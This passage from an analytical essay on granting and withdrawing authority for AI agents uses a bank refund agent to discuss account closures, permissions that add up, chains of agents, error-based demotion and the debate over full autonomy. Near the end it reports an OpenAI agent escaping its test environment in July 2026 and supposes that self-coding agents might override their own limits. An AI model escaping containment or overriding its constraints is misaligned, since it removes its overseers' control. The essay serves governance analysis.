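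The formula doesn't work for the power to close accounts. A closure pays out nothing, so its limit is £0 and the formula gives a largest loss of £0, however many customers lose their accounts. The bank could count people instead, which gives 480, but that still leaves out most of what matters.

When the agent overpays a refund, the bank loses money, and the loss stops growing when the agent stops. When the agent wrongly closes an account, the customer bears most of the harm, which continues until the bank reopens the account. If that takes three days, 480 customers have no access to their money in the meantime, and reopening the accounts won't undo a missed rent payment or a returned salary.

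The bank therefore needs a different test before it gives the agent this power. It should ask how many people the agent could affect before anyone stopped it, how long the bank would take to restore their accounts, and what the bank couldn't restore. It also needs new evidence of accuracy, because 10,000 correct refunds show only that an agent can read complaints about fees. They don't show that it can tell a criminal from a café owner who has sold his van.

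A faster alarm doesn't solve the problem either, because even one wrong closure can do serious harm. The agent could recommend closures and leave each decision to a person. The EU's rule on closing accounts will require human intervention from July 2027, though UK law is more permissive.

### Small permissions that add up

A bank might give an AI agent permission to read customers' contact details in January, change phone numbers in March and send login codes in June. Each addition seems minor, but together they would let anyone who can manipulate the agent take over a customer's account by changing the phone number and then asking for a code. Mitchell and colleagues warn that actions which seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways that are hard to prevent.

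The bank should therefore assess the agent's whole set of permissions whenever it adds one. It should also measure changes from the last full assessment. Suppose a rise of more than 25% in a limit triggers a review, and a manager raises a £50 limit by 20% every month. If the bank compares each new limit with the previous month's, it will never review the agent, even though the limit will pass £5,000 after 26 months. Comparing each new limit with the £50 it originally assessed would trigger a review at the second rise.

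### Chains of low-tier agents

A chain of systems can become riskier even when most of them haven't changed. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses software from several suppliers. One program estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another monitors patients after surgery and uses that estimate to set its alarm's sensitivity. The first supplier then updates its program to improve its accuracy for elderly patients.

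The update is an improvement and falls within a plan the supplier declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm program now receives scores that mean something slightly different from the scores it was tested on. It may fail to warn staff about a patient who is getting worse, even though nobody has changed the alarm program itself.

The European Commission proposes classifying linked systems together, which helps determine the tier of the chain but not who must retest it after one supplier's update. Schnurr leaves open how to divide this responsibility. The hospital is best placed to run the test because only it knows how all the programs fit together, but it depends on each supplier to announce its updates.

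Instructions can also lose their meaning as agents pass them on. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate the share lost after *k* steps as 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*, where *ε* is the share lost at each step. If each step loses 3%, a chain of five agents loses 14% of the original intent and a chain of ten loses 26%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a good way to measure intent. The formula also assumes that agents never go back to the original instructions, although doing so would repair some of the loss.

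Like IMDA, they would give each agent no more authority than the agent before it in the chain. They also want at least one agent to check its work against an independent source. In the bank's case, a refund agent that receives a request from a complaints agent could look up the fee in the customer's account before paying. If three low-tier agents can together close a customer's account, the whole chain belongs in the tier for closing accounts.

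### Withdrawing authority

Firms should sometimes reduce a system's authority, although most discussion of reclassification is about systems that gain it. The system may be making more mistakes, or the firm may no longer have enough staff to supervise it. The system may also have permissions it doesn't need, such as access to a database it hasn't used for a year.

Rising error rates are the easiest reason to turn into a rule. Suppose the bank checks 100 random refunds a week and lowers the agent's limit if it finds three or more errors. If the true error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the bank would have an 88% chance of lowering the limit in the first week. If the rate stayed at 1%, the bank would still lower the limit in about 8% of weeks, or about four times a year. These false alarms may be acceptable if the bank can restore the limit after a quick check.

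Zheng and colleagues propose rating an agent's permission separately from its capability. A bank that does this can cut an agent's authority immediately. It should do so as soon as it suspects a problem and wait for evidence before restoring the authority, since a few days of slower refunds usually do less harm than a few days of wrong ones.

Managers may resist reducing the agent's authority, because the bank may have moved the employees who used to handle refunds, and those who remain may be out of practice. The bank could give each permission an expiry date, so that it lapses unless a manager makes the case for renewing it. Before that date, the bank needs to know who will finish any refunds the agent leaves half done.

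### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that when authority is granted in stages, the stages should end before full autonomy. They rank agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between set paths, chooses tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. The top level is a fully autonomous agent, which they define as one that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints.

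A review of research and product claims about agents considered how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety, accuracy and efficiency. Autonomy can both help and harm some of them. For example, a more autonomous agent can save its user more time, but its errors may also take longer to find. The risks to privacy, safety and security increase as people give up control.

They see many foreseeable harms and "no clear benefit" in the top level, where an agent can create its own code. At lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that creates its own code can find routes its developers never considered, and might override the limits on its own behaviour. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

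Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help people understand human intelligence, compensate for human error, or solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a system with human-level general intelligence should remain under some human control. This answer is persuasive where partial autonomy would bring most of the same benefits, but less so where a person would be too slow to help, such as when a bank has ten seconds to stop an instant payment. Even so, software that holds payments doesn't need to write its own code, so it wouldn't be fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition.

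Another reply is that full autonomy is acceptable, but only as a last stage. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) makes it the last of four stages, with people still setting policy and each advance depending on evidence of safety. The paper draws a comparison with self-driving cars, which supports testing in stages. But cars receive approval for one task under stated conditions, and an agent that can write any code has no such boundary to test. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes a position between ruling out full autonomy and making it the last stage. It says that deploying fully autonomous agents in complex settings is premature at the current stage of development.

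Much of the disagreement is about whether constraints on agents work. An agent that writes code inside a sealed computer isn't fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, so a developer could accept their argument and still build that agent. They doubt that guardrails are reliable, and the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in July 2026 partly supports them. But they review other people's claims and don't compare how often agents at each level cause harm.

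They also put a lot of weight on human judgement. Their example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Catching the error took both human judgement and a second source of information, and a reviewer who sees only the agent's own output has no second source.

A ban on full autonomy would not apply to the refund agent, because the agent uses only tools that the bank has given it. The bank could obey the ban and still let the agent pay out £2.4 million or close 480 accounts in a day.
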